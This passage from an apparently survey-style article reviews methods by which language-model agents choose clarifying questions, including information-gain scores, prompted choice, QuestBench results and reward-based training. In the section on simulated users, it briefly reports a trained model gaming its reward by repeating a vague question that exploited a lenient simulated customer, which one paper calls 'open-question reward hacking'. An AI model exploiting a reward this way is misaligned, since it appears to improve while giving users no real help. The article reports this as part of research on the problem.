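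With α at 0.5, the factor in brackets lies between 0.5 and 1, so importance can at most double a question's score. In the cake example, that isn't enough to put the allergy question first. Even if the allergy had an importance of 1 and the flavour an importance of 0, the allergy question would score 0.469 and the flavour question 1. The agent would ask about the allergy first only if α were below 0.23.

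The importance score also measures how much a number affects the result, which can differ from how much it affects the decision. SAILOR's largest component would count the price of glucose syrup in the Ask2Decide example as important, although the price doesn't change which blend is best.

The uncertainty term is also flawed because it depends on the units used. The system gives each missing number a normal distribution around the language model's guess, with a width proportional to the guess, so the initial entropies differ only because some guesses are larger than others. A weekly wage guessed at 360 yuan has 5.2 bits more entropy than an output guessed at 10 kilograms an hour, because 360 is 36 times 10. If the description gave output in grams, the output would have more entropy than the wage. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution suits several common kinds of number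 poorly, and suggest a log-normal one for positive quantities.

They tested the system on 1,723 problems from seven benchmarks, after removing important numbers from the descriptions. A simulated user supplied the exact number whatever form the question took, even if it was a yes-or-no question. The table shows how often the final result matched the benchmark's answer:

| Benchmark | Problems in the source set | No questions | With importance | Without importance |
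|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4LP | 178 | 16.3% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| EasyLP | 652 | 34.2% | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| NL4OPT | 228 | 13.2% | 78.1% | 77.6% |
| ReSocratic | 403 | 13.1% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| IndustryOR | 42 | 15.0% | 64.3% | 61.9% |
| ComplexOR | 18 | 5.6% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| ComplexLP | 211 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 30.8% |

Asking questions helped a lot, but some of the improvement came from letting the versions that asked also revise their remaining guesses after each answer. Importance made almost no difference. The average over the seven benchmarks was 66.4% with it and 66.1% without it. This small advantage comes from the two smallest benchmarks, where the gaps amount to about one problem each. Across all problems, the version without importance solved about 14 more. Because the extra solver runs needed to estimate importance brought no clear benefit, Sadeghi and colleagues turned it off by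 default in their released software.

This is weak evidence against importance scores in general, because the order of the questions could make little difference in this experiment. The system could ask up to 30 questions but averaged between 1.4 and 5.7, so it could usually ask about every missing number it had found. Sadeghi and colleagues also warn that they chose which numbers to remove using much the same solver measurements that the system uses to calculate importance. They think this favours their method, but it may also have hidden a benefit, because few unimportant numbers were missing and the system therefore had few pointless questions to avoid. A better test would limit the system to one or two questions and remove both trivial and important numbers.

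The choice of language model mattered far more. Success on NL4LP fell from 87.6% to 44.4% when GPT-4o-mini, rather than GPT-5.3-Codex, translated the descriptions. Questions about missing numbers can't fix a program with the wrong structure.

### Counting missing items

The simplest score estimates how complete the agent's information is, without using probabilities or importance. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for diagnosis in traditional Chinese medicine that checks whether it has information about the main complaint, other symptoms, the tongue and the pulse. If too much is missing, it names the gaps and asks about them. It moves on to the diagnosis when its estimate of completeness reaches 0.6 or the user asks it to stop. Another rule stops it if it keeps producing only questions.

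Liu and colleagues call this policy a greedy choice by information gain "in disguise". They argue that asking about a missing item should reduce entropy the most, because the evidence so far does not constrain the answer. They also state that the system scores coverage rather than information gain, because computing the gain would require a model of how patients answer, which the system lacks.

The argument rests on the mistaken assumption that an unpredictable answer is an informative one, as figures from the paper's own insomnia cases show. Teeth marks on the tongue appear in 72% of patients with one syndrome and 54% of patients with another. If only these two diagnoses remain and they are equally likely, the answer to a question about teeth marks has an entropy of 0.95 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. But the question's expected information gain is only 0.025 bits, because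 the marks are common in both groups. Counting missing items gives this question the same score as one that would settle the diagnosis.

The same figures could probably provide a rough answer model, since the frequency of a sign in each group of patients is the probability that a patient in that group will answer "yes". Liu and colleagues propose replacing the count with information gain in future work. For now, the count suits short checklists that experts have limited to items that matter. It requires no predictions, and anyone can verify why the agent asked a question.

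The main experiment did not test how well the count chooses questions. Its 200 test cases were complete descriptions with a list of possible diagnoses, so the agent had nothing to ask. The agent asked questions only in a separate pilot with 539 insomnia cases.

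## Letting a language model choose the question

Prompted choice, in which a language model writes the next question, takes far fewer model calls per turn than BED-LLM. It doesn't need a list of possible goals, and the model can write any question it likes. However, it doesn't give the agent a number to weigh against the burden of asking, so the agent needs another way to decide when to stop.

### What goes into the prompt

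The shortest prompt contains the conversation and an instruction such as "ask a question". Hahn and colleagues tried this for their picture-drawing agents. The questions were noticeably worse than when they also told the model what a good question should do. They proposed four principles:

- No redundancy: don't ask for something the user has already said.
- Uncertainty reduction: ask something whose answer will make the agent less unsure about the picture.
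- Relevance: base the question on the user's request.
- Ease of answering: keep the question short and direct, perhaps with a few likely answers to pick from.

The principles largely overlap with the scores in earlier sections. A redundant question has no information gain, relevance partly captures importance, and ease of answering is a proxy for the user's effort. But the principles don't specify how to weigh one against another. For example, a question that asks two things at once reduces more uncertainty but is harder to answer, and the model has to decide which matters more.

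The prompt that Hahn and colleagues built on these principles is only a few sentences long. It requests a new question, "as concise and direct as possible", about the picture's contents, attributes, layout and style, and doesn't mention uncertainty or probability. The list of topics may matter more than the principles, because it specifies which kinds of detail are worth asking about. The designer of a cake-ordering agent would have to write a different list, and might leave out an important topic such as allergies.

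A longer prompt can include an explicit representation of the agent's beliefs. Hahn and colleagues gave one agent its belief graph, with the probabilities and importance scores. They told it to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible, avoid questions that common sense could answer, and reason step by step before asking.

Reasoning can also help without an explicit belief. In one of the 20 Questions tests by Choudhury and colleagues, the model wrote down what it had established and what information would help most before asking its question. This raised the rate at which GPT-4o identified the target by 15 to 18 percentage points in each of the three categories, but Llama-3.3-70B improved by at most 3 points.

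### Three agents and a hidden picture

In 2024, Hahn and colleagues compared prompted choice with the score that multiplies uncertainty by importance. They built three agents on Gemini 1.5, a Google language model, and had each produce its pictures with the image generator Imagen 3:

- The score agent picks the detail with the highest score, and a language model turns it into a multiple-choice question.
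- The belief agent has the model write a question after reading the belief graph and the conversation.
- The principles agent has the model write a question from the conversation and the short prompt described above.

Each test started with a target picture and a detailed description of it. The agent saw only a short summary. A simulated user, also a prompted language model, answered the agent's questions from the detailed description. After 15 questions, the agent drew its final picture.

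The pictures came from three collections. COCO-Captions contains images with short captions, which Gemini expanded into detailed descriptions. ImageInWords has realistic and cartoon images with long descriptions written by people. DesignBench is a set of 30 scenes that Hahn and colleagues assembled with artists and designers in mind.

The table gives two of their measures. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Pro judges how well the final picture fits the detailed description. In the second, a separate vision model compares the picture directly with the target.

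| Measure and collection | No questions | Score agent | Belief agent | Principles agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to description, COCO-Captions | 0.298 | 0.583 | 0.663 | 0.775 |
| Fit to description, ImageInWords | 0.371 | 0.506 | 0.570 | 0.662 |
| Fit to description, DesignBench | 0.353 | 0.685 | 0.855 | 0.955 |
| Similarity to target, COCO-Captions | 0.517 | 0.627 | 0.614 | 0.658 |
| Similarity to target, ImageInWords | 0.515 | 0.555 | 0.565 | 0.588 |
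| Similarity to target, DesignBench | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.642 | 0.692 |

The principles agent came first in every row. Its lead of 0.1 over the belief agent on DesignBench is weak evidence that it is better, because the spread of the scores suggests that nearly every picture scored close to 0 or 1, which would make the gap a difference of about three of the 30 scenes. But the gap was about as large on the other two collections.

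Hahn and colleagues also measured how much probability each agent's final belief gave to the details of the true description. This is the logarithmic score that Bernardo used to justify information gain, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. On DesignBench, it fell from 321 without questions to 295 for the score agent, 271 for the belief agent and 257 for the principles agent. The principles agent therefore learned about two and a half times as much as the score agent in the same number of turns, although it never calculated a probability to choose a question. The measure is rough because it treats all details as independent and gives no credit for believing in a Siamese cat when the description says Persian.

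### What people thought of the pictures and questions

Three raters ranked the four pictures for each target, once by content and once by style. There were about 250 targets each from COCO-Captions and ImageInWords, and 21 from DesignBench. The table shows how often each method's picture came first:

| Criterion and collection | No questions | Score agent | Belief agent | Principles agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
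| Content, COCO-Captions | 18.4% | 20.3% | 31.6% | 29.7% |
| Content, ImageInWords | 21.5% | 23.5% | 30.7% | 24.4% |
| Content, DesignBench | 12.7% | 19.0% | 31.7% | 36.5% |
| Style, COCO-Captions | 10.3% | 13.3% | 25.3% | 51.1% |
| Style, ImageInWords | 15.6% | 20.1% | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| Style, DesignBench | 3.2% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 63.5% |

The principles agent's advantage here is mostly in style. The belief agent won on content in both of the larger collections, so the human ratings don't support the automatic ranking on content. Content matters most for question choice because it shows whether the agent found out what belongs in the picture.

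Hahn and colleagues report that raters preferred an agent's picture to the one drawn without questions in more than 80% of cases. But three of the four pictures came from agents, so raters choosing at random would have put an agent's picture first 75% of the time. When judging content on ImageInWords, raters did so 78.5% of the time. By this measure, asking 15 questions improved content only slightly.

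Raters also looked for faults in about 8,000 questions from each agent and found them in at most 14%. The main fault was excessive length for the belief and principles agents, and asking questions that produced no new information for the score agent. In one conversation, the score agent asked whether the picture contained a cake after the user had requested one. This can happen when the language model that writes the belief graph gives an item the user has already requested a probability below 100% and a high importance.

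The belief agent had a related problem. Hahn and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it relied too heavily on the importance scores and asked worse questions when those scores were wrong. But the experiment doesn't show that the belief graph itself made the automatic results worse, because the belief agent also had different instructions and reasoned in writing before each question.

### How the test rewards broad questions

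None of the three agents maximised expected information gain, so the experiment shows only that prompted choice beat one rough substitute for it. The comparison was also uneven, because the score agent had to ask about one detail at a time and offer a list of options, and the model that worded its questions didn't see the conversation. Its poor results could come from the form of its questions as much as from its choice of topic.

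The principles agent had no such restriction. It asked open-ended questions, such as "What else is present in the image?", and compound ones, such as one that asked what a cake was standing on, its colour and its shape. Hahn and colleagues note that these questions are harder to answer but yield more information. The test counted each as a single turn, however much work the answer required.

The best question can depend on whether the burden on the user is counted per turn or per fact. In the cake example, an agent could ask about the flavour and the allergy in one question, which is worth 5.25 (4.5 for the allergy and 0.75 for the flavour). If we subtract 1 for every turn, the combined question scores 4.25 and the allergy question 3.5, so the agent should ask about both. If we subtract 1 for every fact, the combined question scores 3.25 and the allergy question still scores 3.5, so the agent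 should ask only about the allergy.

The simulated user made broad questions look even better. It had a complete description to read from and did not get impatient. An open-ended question prompts it to copy out much of that description, and the test then scores the picture against the same description. A real person who asks for a picture of a rabbit near a cat may have no idea what else is in it, and may answer only part of a three-part question.

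Another weakness is that Gemini models asked the questions, answered them, wrote many of the descriptions and judged how well the final pictures fitted. A model may easily extract details from a description that a similar model wrote. The comparison with the target picture partly guards against this because it used a different vision model. It mostly gave the same ranking, but with smaller differences.

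Fifteen turns is also a long conversation for one picture. On ImageInWords, the fit to the description levelled off or fell after about ten questions, although the similarity to the target kept rising. A fairer test would stop each agent after the same number of words or the same amount of a real person's time.

### Why prompted choice does worse at 20 Questions

Prompting a model to choose the question works clearly worse at 20 Questions than calculating information gain. In tests by Choudhury and colleagues, prompted models found the target in 30% of games, or 40% with written reasoning, compared with 71% for BED-LLM, which calculates information gain. These figures are averages over six models and three categories. They don't contradict the picture experiment, because BED-LLM is a much stronger method than a score that multiplies uncertainty by importance. Differences between the tasks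 probably matter too.

One difference is the kind of answer the user can give. A yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit on average, and a badly chosen question yields much less. If only one in ten of the remaining possibilities would produce a "yes", the expected gain is 0.469 bits. Twenty such questions provide 9.4 bits, enough to tell apart about 670 equally likely items, whereas twenty questions that split the possibilities evenly can tell apart more than a million. A user who answers "What else is present in the image?" with a full sentence can provide more than 1 bit, which makes up for a poorly chosen question.

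The goal is also broader in the picture task. A picture has dozens of undecided details, and the agent learns something by asking about almost any of them. A model that picks the tenth most useful question loses little, since it can ask the others later. In 20 Questions, the agent has to identify one item, so a question is useful only if it helps narrow down the items that remain. Language models keep track of those items poorly, which is why BED-LLM needs its filter.

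Finally, the tasks require different degrees of precision. A picture can resemble its target even if the agent never learned what the table was made of, but an agent that guesses "leopard" when the animal is a cheetah gets no credit.

The earlier film and video tests fit this explanation. Both had broad goals and gave partial credit, and prompted choice did relatively well in both. Researchers could test the explanation directly by allowing the picture agents only yes-or-no questions and seeing whether the principles agent still wins.

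### Choosing the one missing fact

It is hard to say whether a model picked the best question about a picture, because many questions would have been reasonable. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses puzzles in which some questions are provably right. Each puzzle lacks one fact that the model needs to solve it, and the model picks a question from a list. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many are left. The right question is how many she had at the start. Asking how many she ate is useless because that number is already in the puzzle.

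If θ is the solution and the agent gives every remaining possibility some probability, expected information gain would always pick a right question. The answer to a right question determines the solution, so its gain equals the solution's entire entropy, while any other question leaves some uncertainty. QuestBench therefore tests whether a model can find the most informative question by its own judgement, without the complications of unreliable answers or unequal stakes.

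The puzzles cover logic, planning and maths. The logic puzzles give rules about an imaginary person, such as "anyone who is jittery and strange is also stubborn", and the goal is to work out whether the person has some property. In the planning puzzles, the goal is to find the shortest way to rearrange a stack of blocks when the starting position is partly unknown, and some of these puzzles need no question. The maths puzzles are school problems, written as equations or in words. The lists contain 38 options on average for logic and 46 for planning, but only three or four for maths.

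The table shows how often models picked a right question. The last row gives the result for a simple search program that works through the rules for up to ten steps.

| Method | Logic | Planning | Maths, equations | Maths, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
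| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to reason first | 36.8% | 34.0% | 74.2% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 31.6% | 16.4% | 99.3% | 92.0% |
| Search program | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

The models did well when they had few facts to consider and badly when they had many. Telling them to reason first had no consistent effect. It raised Claude's planning score from 7.5% to 34.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 24.5% to 16.4%. The search program scored nearly perfectly, so explicit calculation is much more reliable once someone has written the problem down as rules. The program was given those rules in advance, but writing them is the hard part in conversation.

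On planning problems, o1-preview's success rate hardly depended on how many steps a search would need, but it fell sharply as the share of right questions in the list shrank. Li and colleagues suggest that some models were guessing or checking the options one at a time.

To test whether the models chose poorly because they couldn't solve the underlying puzzles, Li and colleagues filled in a missing fact and kept only the puzzles that a model could then solve. On planning, Gemini's success at picking the question rose from 47.3% to 53.8%, so skill at the task explains part of the difficulty. On logic it stayed at 37.4%, because Gemini had solved a completed version of every puzzle. But the logic check was lenient, since the solution is always "true" or "false" and one correct answer was enough. Across all models, success at solving a puzzle correlated only moderately with success at choosing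 its question (0.22 to 0.40).

A model that doesn't notice that a fact is missing won't ask about it. In another test, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete puzzles and told the models to answer "not sure" if they lacked a fact. In planning, 41.8% of the puzzles were incomplete, but without written reasoning, Gemini said "not sure" in only 1.4% of cases, Claude in 4.6% and GPT-4o in 0.7%. Noticing that a fact was missing correlated only weakly with identifying which one, at about 0.1 in logic and planning. A prompt that makes a model ask more often may therefore not improve its questions.

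These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. But some newer models still have difficulty choosing good questions in more realistic tasks. In Ask2Decide, models from 2026 were only slightly more likely to learn facts that affected the plan than similar facts that didn't.

### What OpenAI tells its assistants to do

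Companies that deploy assistants also write principles for asking questions, which they can put in a prompt or train a model to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document but acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so.

According to the document, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. This informally subtracts the burden of asking from the value of the answer, and uncertainty that doesn't affect the result gets no weight. The assistant should first look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web, which can provide it without taking up the user's time. If the remaining question is trivial, it should state an assumption that the user can correct. Usually it should attempt the task and mention what further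 information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

OpenAI illustrates this with examples:

| Request | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and offer to correct it |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, or use what the assistant remembers about the user |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
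| Python code translated to JavaScript, with only code as output | Assume a runtime environment and name it in a comment |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medicine |

The number of possible meanings doesn't explain these choices. The user can correct a wrong guess about Rochester with one more message, but a wrong guess about a pill could be dangerous. It is less clear why the first two examples are treated differently, since the user could correct a wrong team as easily as a wrong city. The question about the card asks for several things at once, much like the principles agent's questions.

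OpenAI gives stricter advice for agents that act on a user's behalf. The agent and the user should agree in advance on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. This agreement should settle "the most consequential uncertainties" about the user's goals without unnecessary questions. In one example, a user wants an agent to book a business trip to London. Before booking, the agent lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks the user to confirm or correct them. In a coding example, the user has already chosen to have changes applied automatically, so the assistant fixes a bug without asking. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm every trivial step may start to approve everything without reading it.

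The same inattention limits how far stated assumptions can replace questions. Suppose the cake agent writes that it will order an ordinary cake unless a guest has a nut allergy, then waits for a reply. Replying costs the host 1, as before, but only the one host in ten with an allergic guest needs to reply. If such a host overlooks the message with probability m, the expected cost is

0.1 × [(1 − m) × 1 + m × 100] = 0.1 + 9.9m

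Asking every host directly incurs a loss of 1, so the stated assumption is better only if fewer than about 9% of these hosts overlook it. The agent can safely state an assumption about the flavour. It will be wrong three times in four, and a wrong flavour is a loss of 1 to the user whether they correct it or eat it, so the expected loss is 0.75, less than the loss from asking.

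## Training a model to ask informative questions

Training can combine the better questions of BED-LLM with the low computing needs of prompted choice. During training, a program calculates how informative the model's questions are and adjusts the model to write informative ones more often. After training, the model writes questions without this calculation. Researchers call this *amortising* the calculation. Statisticians do the same when they train policies to choose doses and measurements in adaptive experiments.

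### Learning from better and worse questions

In 2024, Mazzaccara and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open model, to ask informative questions in their version of 20 Questions, where the items are listed in advance. The model wrote a question about eight items and predicted the answer for each one. It kept writing questions until the predicted answers split the items evenly, which gains 1 bit. A program paired that question with the earlier attempts that gained less than 0.8 bits, producing 55,000 pairs. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the better text in each pair more probable and the worse text less probable.

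| Test items | Games won, before and after training | Average gain per question in won games (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 new items from similar categories | 56.7% → 68.9% | 0.34 → 0.45 |
| 8 everyday things | 51.1% → 61.1% | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| 8 celebrities | 71.1% → 72.2% | 0.35 → 0.47 |
| 16 new items from similar categories | 44.4% → 51.1% | 0.31 → 0.38 |
| 29 items, many of them abstract | 17.2% → 31.0% | 0.31 → 0.28 |

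The model trained only on animals, clothes, weapons, fruit and vegetables, but it also asked more informative questions about celebrities. The last row is weak evidence because it covers only 29 games, and the improvement is just four more wins.

Training made the model less likely to ask a useless question after a "no". If half the items were birds and half were mammals, the original model often asked "Is it a bird?", heard "no", and then asked "Is it a mammal?", which gains no information. In games with eight items, 74.1% of the original model's questions after a "no" had zero gain, and training reduced this to 61.6%. Training only on the good questions, without the worse ones for contrast, lowered the share of games won from 56.7% to 46.6% on the first set of items.

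### A reward based on the true goal

This method needs a list of items to count. For goals that nobody can list, Deng and colleagues use the reward mentioned in the first section, which is how much a simulated user's reply raises the model's probability for the true goal θ*:

R = log p(θ* | h, q, y) − log p(θ* | h)

To see how this relates to expected information gain, suppose that the true goal is drawn from the model's own belief, and the answer from its answer model. The average reward for a question is then

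Σ p(θ | h) Σ p(y | θ, q) log₂ [ p(θ | h, q, y) / p(θ | h) ]

The second section showed that this average equals the expected information gain. In the cake example, the reward for asking about allergies is 3.32 bits if a guest is allergic, because "yes" raises the probability of the truth from 0.1 to 1. If no guest is allergic, the reward is only 0.152 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, these rewards average 0.469 bits, as before. A single reward can be far from the average, so the model needs many examples to learn a question's average reward.

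In practice, the goals come from a training set, where their frequencies can differ from the model's belief. Training can therefore correct overconfidence that the model can't detect from its own belief. Suppose the model gives an allergy a probability of 0.1%, but 10% of the parties in the training set have an allergic guest. By the model's own calculation, the allergy question gains 0.011 bits. The question's average reward in training is 0.998 bits, because the model occasionally earns a large reward for discovering an allergy it had almost ruled out.

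A training set can also have the opposite effect, teaching the model to ask a question less often. If the model puts the chance of an allergy at 10% but no party in the training set has one, the reward for asking about allergies is 0.152 bits instead of 0.469.

The answers come from the simulated user, so a false answer can make the reward negative. If a forgetful host says "no" when a guest is allergic, the probability of an allergy falls from 10% to 2.2%, and the model receives a reward of −2.2 bits even though its question was sensible.

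Deng and colleagues write each goal as a short text and average the log probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of it. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes and pay with a gift card. Asking how the customer wants to pay scored 0.65, while asking them to confirm the exchange they had already requested scored −0.05.

This reward ignores stakes, just as expected information gain does. If all seven-digit numbers are equally likely, the card number in the example contains 23 bits, almost ten times as much as the whole cake order. The shop needs that number, but the reward would be just as high for asking about an equally long reference number that nobody needed, if the goal text included it.

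### Results with customer service agents

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to assist a separate agent that handles customer service requests with software tools. After each tool call, the small model either asks the customer a question or decides that none is needed, which earns a reward of zero. During training, it wrote eight responses to each situation, and the training program made those with above-average rewards more likely.

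All the training tasks concerned a shop. The researchers tested the model on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

| Who asks the extra questions | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Extra questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained model | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Model trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
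| Model trained on log p(θ* \| h, q, y) alone | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Model trained on the full reward | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The trained model asked less than a third as many questions as the untrained one and completed more tasks. The differences in completion are small, since one airline task is worth 2 percentage points. Better questions could also do little to help this agent, because most of its failures had causes other than missing information. Even when the customer stated everything at the start, it completed only 20% of the shop tasks and 16% of the airline tasks.

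The gap in the fourth row is puzzling because the term left out, log p(θ* | h), is the same for all eight responses to a situation. Training compares each response with the average of its group, so subtracting the same number from every reward should make no difference. The gap may reflect variation between training runs or some detail of the implementation, and it isn't good evidence that the subtraction matters.

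Across five agents, the trained model raised the average completion rate from 23.6% to 27.0%. On average, each agent completed about three more airline tasks and fewer than two more shop tasks. The paper reports a gain of 3.7 points, but its figures for the individual agents average 3.4.

### Removing only the reply

CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues propose in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trains a model to answer questions about documents and tables, and to ask for clarification when a query is ambiguous. It rewards a clarifying question by

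log p(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log p(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

The question stays in both versions, and only the user's reply is removed. This matters because a question can change a language model's predictions before anyone answers it. For example, the mention of lemon in "Would you like lemon?" might make the model more likely to predict a lemon cake. Deng and colleagues compare the conversation before the question with the conversation after the reply, so their reward could include this effect.

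In CIGAsk, a fixed copy of the model calculates the probabilities. When Li and colleagues had the model being trained score its own questions instead, answer quality fell from 0.795 to 0.607, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with the correct answer. They attribute this to the reward shifting as the model changes. Deng and colleagues also had the model score itself, but their training remained stable, so the problem may depend on the task.

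The information reward applies only when the model asks something, so CIGAsk adds a bonus to teach it when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for asking about a clear one or failing to ask about an ambiguous one. All versions below also earn a reward for the correct final answer. The model has 7 billion parameters, and the test contains 1,952 queries about financial reports:

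| Additional rewards | Answer quality | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Adding the information reward improved the answers both with and without the bonus, which is some of the most direct evidence that the reward helps. The effect was larger in a model with 3 billion parameters. Without the information reward, that model learned to ask questions roughly as often as it did with the reward, but its answers after asking were almost always wrong. Each result comes from a single training run.

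The model trained with the full method still asks too many questions. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the model's questions concern queries that were already clear. The same training reduced questions about clear queries to 3.1% in Gemma-2-9B, another open model.

### Using disagreement between models

Both rewards require a known goal or correct answer. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, avoid this by measuring how much several language models disagree. They build each training example as follows:

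1. Five models answer the user's query. A program groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups.
2. If the query seems to need clarification, a model writes three questions about different missing details, and imagines the user's reply to each.
3. The five models answer again with each reply added, and the program recalculates the entropy.
4. The question with the largest drop in entropy becomes the example for training.

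This differs from expected information gain in two ways. The entropy is over answers to the query, so it can reflect gaps in the models' knowledge as well as uncertainty about what the user wants. The program also uses one imagined reply instead of averaging over the possible ones, which can misrepresent a question's value. The earlier question about dietary restrictions gains 0.211 bits on average, but would score 0.374 if the imagined reply were "no" and −0.531 if it were "yes". Five answers are also a small sample and can produce only seven different entropy values.

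Even this rough score helped. Yang and colleagues trained two models in the same way, except that the questions for one of them were chosen without the entropy score. The table shows how often each model asked about the detail that the test's authors had marked as missing, as judged by a language model:

| Test | Chosen without the score | Chosen by drop in entropy | Further training by reinforcement |
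|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM | 43.1% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| IN3 | 50.5% | 71.6% | 63.2% |
| CLAMBER | 45.0% | 62.3% | 63.7% |

Further training rewarded the model for matching the examples. It made little difference on two tests and lowered the result on IN3, which has only about 100 queries. In a separate comparison, experts and ordinary users preferred the final model's responses to those of most other models, though they often saw no difference when the other model was large. These raters judged single responses and didn't hold conversations.

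### Rewarding only the final result

A model can also learn to ask questions without any measure of information, if asking leads to better results. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a task, such as recommending a book, and a description of an invented person, and GPT-4 wrote an ideal response for that person. A smaller model then questioned a simulated version of the person in ten separate conversations, without seeing the description. The researchers trained the smaller model on the conversation that made the ideal response most probable.

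This is close to an information reward. Before the conversation, the ideal response has the same probability in all ten cases, so the conversation that makes it most probable also raises its probability the most. The main difference is that this reward applies to the whole conversation and doesn't show which question helped.

GPT-4 preferred the responses of a model trained for two rounds to those of the original model in 72% of cases. When the original model wrote the responses based on the trained model's conversations, the figure was 57%, and it fell to 50% after a third round of training. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from using the answers better, not from asking better questions.

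*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each response the model might give by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. The reward is the quality of the result, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, plus a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. The reward has no term for information gain, but apart from the interactivity rating, it resembles the value of information minus a penalty for asking.

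A reward for the final result reflects the stakes, so it would teach a cake-ordering model to ask about the allergy before the flavour. It can also reward a question that becomes useful only later, such as asking Ann where she is. However, a single result at the end gives little information about which questions were useful, so this training can go very badly, as it did with CIGAsk's smaller model.

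Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way. It solved 16.5% of difficult maths problems in conversation with a simulated user, compared with 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions. On coding problems the figures were 13.0% and 11.0%.

They also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants, which were the original model, the prompted model and the trained model. People using the trained model finished 10.4% faster than those using the original and 15.6% faster than those using the prompted one, and they gave it higher ratings. Some still complained that it asked for information they had already provided. This is the only study in this section in which people answered a trained model's questions, and the model's reward had no information term.

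### Questions fitted to a simulated user

Deng and colleagues first trained their model with an ordinary simulated customer. The model soon learned to ask "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" over and over, because the customer revealed the next part of the goal each time. The question was informative with this customer, but the simulated answers made vague questions look better than they would be with most people.

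The researchers replaced this customer with a stricter one that answers vague questions with "No, that's all." Li and colleagues give their simulated user a similar instruction. *InfoPO* (2026), which rewards a question according to how much the reply changes the agent's next action, calls the same risk "open-question reward hacking".

Training a model only with strict users can introduce the opposite bias, because the model learns not to ask questions like "Is there anything else I should know?" Some people answer that question helpfully, and their answer may reveal a goal that the agent never considered, such as a vegan cake. None of these studies measured how often real people give a useful answer to such questions.

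Simulated users also make mistakes, so a good question could receive a low reward. Li and colleagues found that training with an open 7-billion-parameter model as the simulated user worked almost as well as training with GPT-4o (answer quality was 0.783 and 0.795, respectively), but answer quality fell to 0.677 with a 3-billion-parameter model. In a check of eight conversations, the 3-billion-parameter model gave a reply that matched the user's intention only once. When asked which expense the user meant, for example, it named the wrong one.

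A simulated user's replies can be accurate but too uniform. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained tool-using agents with two versions of the same simulated user, one with predictable replies and one with more varied replies. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards in training, but its ability to complete tasks declined, which didn't happen with the varied user. Andukuri and colleagues found a milder dependence on the simulator, with their 72% preference rate falling to 65% and 62% when other models simulated the person.

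### New tasks, cost and inspection

The evidence that this training transfers to new tasks is encouraging, but the tasks tested were fairly similar to the training tasks. The model that Deng and colleagues trained on shop tasks also helped with airline tasks, though both come from the same benchmark and use the same kind of simulated customer. CollabLLM's model, which learned to ask questions while helping with code, was also tested on reading. There it asked a question in response to 52.8% of ambiguous queries, compared with 16.3% for the original model, but it also did so for 27.7% of clear ones, up from 9.6%. Li and colleagues retrained CIGAsk for each of their three main datasets, so those results don't show that one trained model works on all of them.

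Training can also make a model too specialised. Yang and colleagues trained a model only on examples from IN3. It correctly judged whether a query needed clarification in 89.8% of IN3 cases, but in only 56.0% of CLAMBER cases, where half the queries need clarification.

The calculation takes a lot of computing, but it is only needed to build the training set. CLAIM makes up to 25 model calls for each training example and a single call per query afterwards. The trained model was about as good as the procedure that produced its examples, asking about the right detail more often on two of the three tests and less often on the third. Building the training set of about 10,000 examples takes roughly as much computing as running the full procedure on 10,000 real queries, so a busy service would soon save more than it had used. CIGAsk's larger model took 22 hours to train on eight high-end processors,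 and the model that Deng and colleagues trained took 7 to 12 hours on four less powerful ones.

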